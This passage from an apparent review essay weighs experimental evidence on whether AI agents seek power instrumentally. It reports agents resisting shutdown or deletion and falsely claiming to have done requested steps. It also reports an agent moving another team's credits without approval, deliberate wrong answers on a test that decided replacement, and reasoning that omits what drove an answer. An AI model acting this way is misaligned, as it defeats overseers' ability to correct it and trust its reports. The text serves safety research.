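Reinforcement learning may encourage planning, since a model trained on its own outputs has to continue from its earlier choices. If so, it might also encourage power-seeking. In 2025, He and colleagues introduced the benchmark InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning were more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover subjects such as evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. However, comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning if the models also differ in size, data and safety training.

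Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. It then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, by a method called DPO. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. GPT-4o judged whether each response to the benchmark showed instrumental behaviour:

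| Point in training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

In the smaller model, the rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell well below where it had started, so comparing only the first and last versions would have hidden the peak. The rate also ended lower in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, at 22.4% in the final version compared with 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning.

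The exact rates are uncertain. With 76 tasks, the fall from 25.0% to 11.8% means a drop from 19 responses to 9. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at the peak, though on 88% for the final model. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off more of the later versions' proposals if those versions reasoned at greater length.

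More importantly, the judge scored a single written response to each task. One task asks the model how it would organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and invites it to consider "indirect or subtle approaches". Nothing happens as a result of the answer, so the benchmark measures only expressed behaviour. As with the bakery advice, a model with a high score may have produced a scheming plan without choosing its words for their effects. A low score could mean that the model has fewer such ideas or only that it writes them down less often.

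The result counts against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always brings more talk of power. It is less relevant to, for example, an agent trained to run a business, because rewarding a system for correct maths answers gives it little reason to learn that money or continued operation is useful. Alparslan and colleagues make a similar point about how narrow such rewards are, and warn against treating their result as evidence that models trained this way are safe.

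### Mistakes on long tasks

A plan to gain power over several weeks requires what Carlsmith calls execution coherence: the system has to stick to it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail in the same way each time, as a system with the wrong goal would, or in a different way each time. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the error into two parts:

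error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ between runs. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose an agent's program has to pass a test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the program fails on every run, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0, so the incoherence is 0%. If it fails on one run in ten, the average error of 0.1 is the sum of a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so the incoherence is 90%.

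Across science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, the models became more inconsistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because even on a single science question or programming task, incoherence was higher in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but at least as incoherent on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

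This suggests that accidents may be more common than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, as Hägele and colleagues conclude. But the measure doesn't test for planning. An agent could plan carefully in every run and still get different results because it started with a different idea each time. It could also reliably complete its assigned task, and so make no errors, while renting servers for itself.

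The study also leaves out an important source of consistent failure, which is training that rewards the wrong thing. Its tasks had clear correct answers, and the researchers didn't think the models had been trained this way. They worry that the bias from such training could come to dominate as models improve. The frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

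### What written reasoning can establish

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, but the written reasoning can include a plan that didn't cause the action or omit one that did. For example, an agent might write that shutdown would prevent it from finishing and then disable the shutdown script, even though that reasoning didn't cause it to do so.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a hint about the answer to multiple-choice questions. The hint often changed the model's answer, but the model mentioned it in its reasoning in only about 20–30% of those cases. A model might similarly take a resource out of habit and explain the choice in terms of the task. Training against suspicious reasoning can make this worse, because the model may continue the behavior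 but stop mentioning it.

Written reasoning can also contain a plan that doesn't affect what the model does. A model that has learned how fictional computers talk may write a speech about survival, then take an action it would have taken anyway. But the model writes its reasoning before acting and reads it while choosing the action, so the reasoning can have more influence than an excuse that a person invents afterwards. Researchers could test whether a written plan affects the action by rewriting the plan and checking whether the action changes, as they did with the internal plans of the Sokoban network.

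Zhang and colleagues tested fifteen models on 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up access to a system. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then changed one feature of the situation at a time and examined the reasons the agents gave.

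When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it preserved itself and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%. The share in which it preserved itself and cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases that cited the task and left those that cited its own fate unchanged. An agent's stated reasons are better evidence of why it acted if they change with the relevant facts across runs than if they appear in a single transcript. But the same facts could affect the action and the explanation separately.

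Agents' ordinary statements to the user were much less reliable, matching what the agents did in only 43% of the self-preservation cases. In 35%, the agent promised to take the step the user wanted but never took it, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step it hadn't. A judge who read only the conversation would often have seen cooperation.

Even the record of actions needs interpretation. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, at 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, though they accept that deferring can be reasonable. Omohundro was hardly describing agents that return important decisions to humans.

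### Changing only whether the act would help

If an agent seeks power because it would help achieve a goal, the agent should stop when power no longer helps. The most informative experiment therefore keeps the goal, the threat and the rules the same and changes only whether the power-seeking act would work, like telling the delivery robot that its switch is broken. This tests planning-driven behaviour more directly than counting how often agents misbehave.

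Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, included such a change in an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in 11 environments. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see and can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. They independently varied twelve features of the environments. Six were strategic, such as a threat to the AI, a conflict between its goal and people's goals, or whether the misbehaviour would work. The other six included general instructions, the date and the amount of irrelevant material.

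They estimated the effects with a model in which each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour:

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting odds for a given model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Measuring effects by odds allows a fair comparison between environments where misbehaviour is rare and those where it is common.

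Strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well, and the balance showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Giving the AI a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, had some of the largest effects, but whether the misbehaviour would work had only a small one. In one version, the user was due to meet the recipient of an email later that day, so failing to send the email wouldn't keep the information from the recipient. Järviniemi and colleagues take this small effect as some evidence that consequences drove the models' misbehaviour less strongly than the more dramatic features of the story did.

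They give two reasons for caution. They don't know whether the models recognised that the act would be useless, and they had usually described the goal conflict at length but the act's usefulness only briefly. A planner that missed the calendar entry would have behaved the same way. They also found that more capable models responded more strongly to goal conflict, but this may not reflect growing strategic awareness. In the transcripts they read from the environment with the largest effect, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the requested email, which may have been a sensible response to the conflict.

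Misbehaviour was so rare at first that Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust the environments to produce it. Such adjustments are a common source of bias. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat did nothing, because they selected wording that happened to work with the threat in place. The team reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and random models.

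Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found a much clearer effect. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks on a computer, such as preventing a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers ran every task in eight versions, with 210 runs of each version:

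| Version | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Success is described as critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and the agent faces termination | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

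The two permitted versions had the same rules, but agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and only once when it didn't. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, while describing the task as critical had none. We would expect these results if the agents were looking for ways to complete the task. Imitation of dramatic stories does not easily explain them, since the more dramatic versions produced no more shortcuts than the baseline.

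Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 runs with a shortcut and confirmed that it served the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those 83, the agent tried the official procedure first. One model, GLM-5.1, was still 500 credits short after doing everything the rules allowed, so it took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort out the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The transfer would have been equally useful to both models, so the difference between them concerns premise 4, that the gain from seeking power outweighs the system's other motives.

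The evidence for premise 1 is still limited. Using a permitted shortcut isn't misbehaviour, and the experiment had no version in which the shortcut was both forbidden and useless. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts. Language models are also trained on text about many people who found workarounds when they were short of money, so they may have learned to respond to signs that a workaround is useful without predicting anything. Since the shortcuts differed from task to task, the experiment is stronger evidence that usefulness matters than that different goals lead to the same means.

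The two studies may disagree because they gave agents different reasons to misbehave. In *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut led directly to the result the user had asked for. In many *Propensity Inference* environments, the misbehaviour protected the AI or served a goal that conflicted with people's wishes. Current agents may be good at choosing means to an assigned task but much less consistent when the supposed aim is their own. This explanation is tentative, because it was probably also easier to notice that the shortcut was useful in the office tasks.

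Monitoring provides another test of strategic behaviour, because an agent that knew it was breaking the rules and expected people to stop it if they found out should break them less often when watched. In the office tasks, monitored agents took the shortcut slightly more often, though the difference of two runs could easily be chance. Järviniemi and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent effects of oversight, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect when they changed the consequences of being seen. These results count against careful scheming in these experiments, but not against planning by an agent that sees nothing wrong with its plan.

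Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differ in who or what a decision would harm. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents resisted a budget cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%). So a good deal of what looks like self-preservation protects something else, and an agent that keeps running to save the notes might be doing so as a means to an end.

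In another pair, an agent took a short knowledge test. It deliberately gave wrong answers in 5% of runs when nothing depended on its score, and in 24% when doing well meant that it would be replaced and its weights deleted. The agent may have chosen its answers for their consequences, or the frightening story in the second version might have produced wrong answers by itself. A third version, in which the agent will be replaced and deleted whatever its score, could help separate these explanations. The story would be just as frightening, but a planner trying to survive would have no reason to fail the test.
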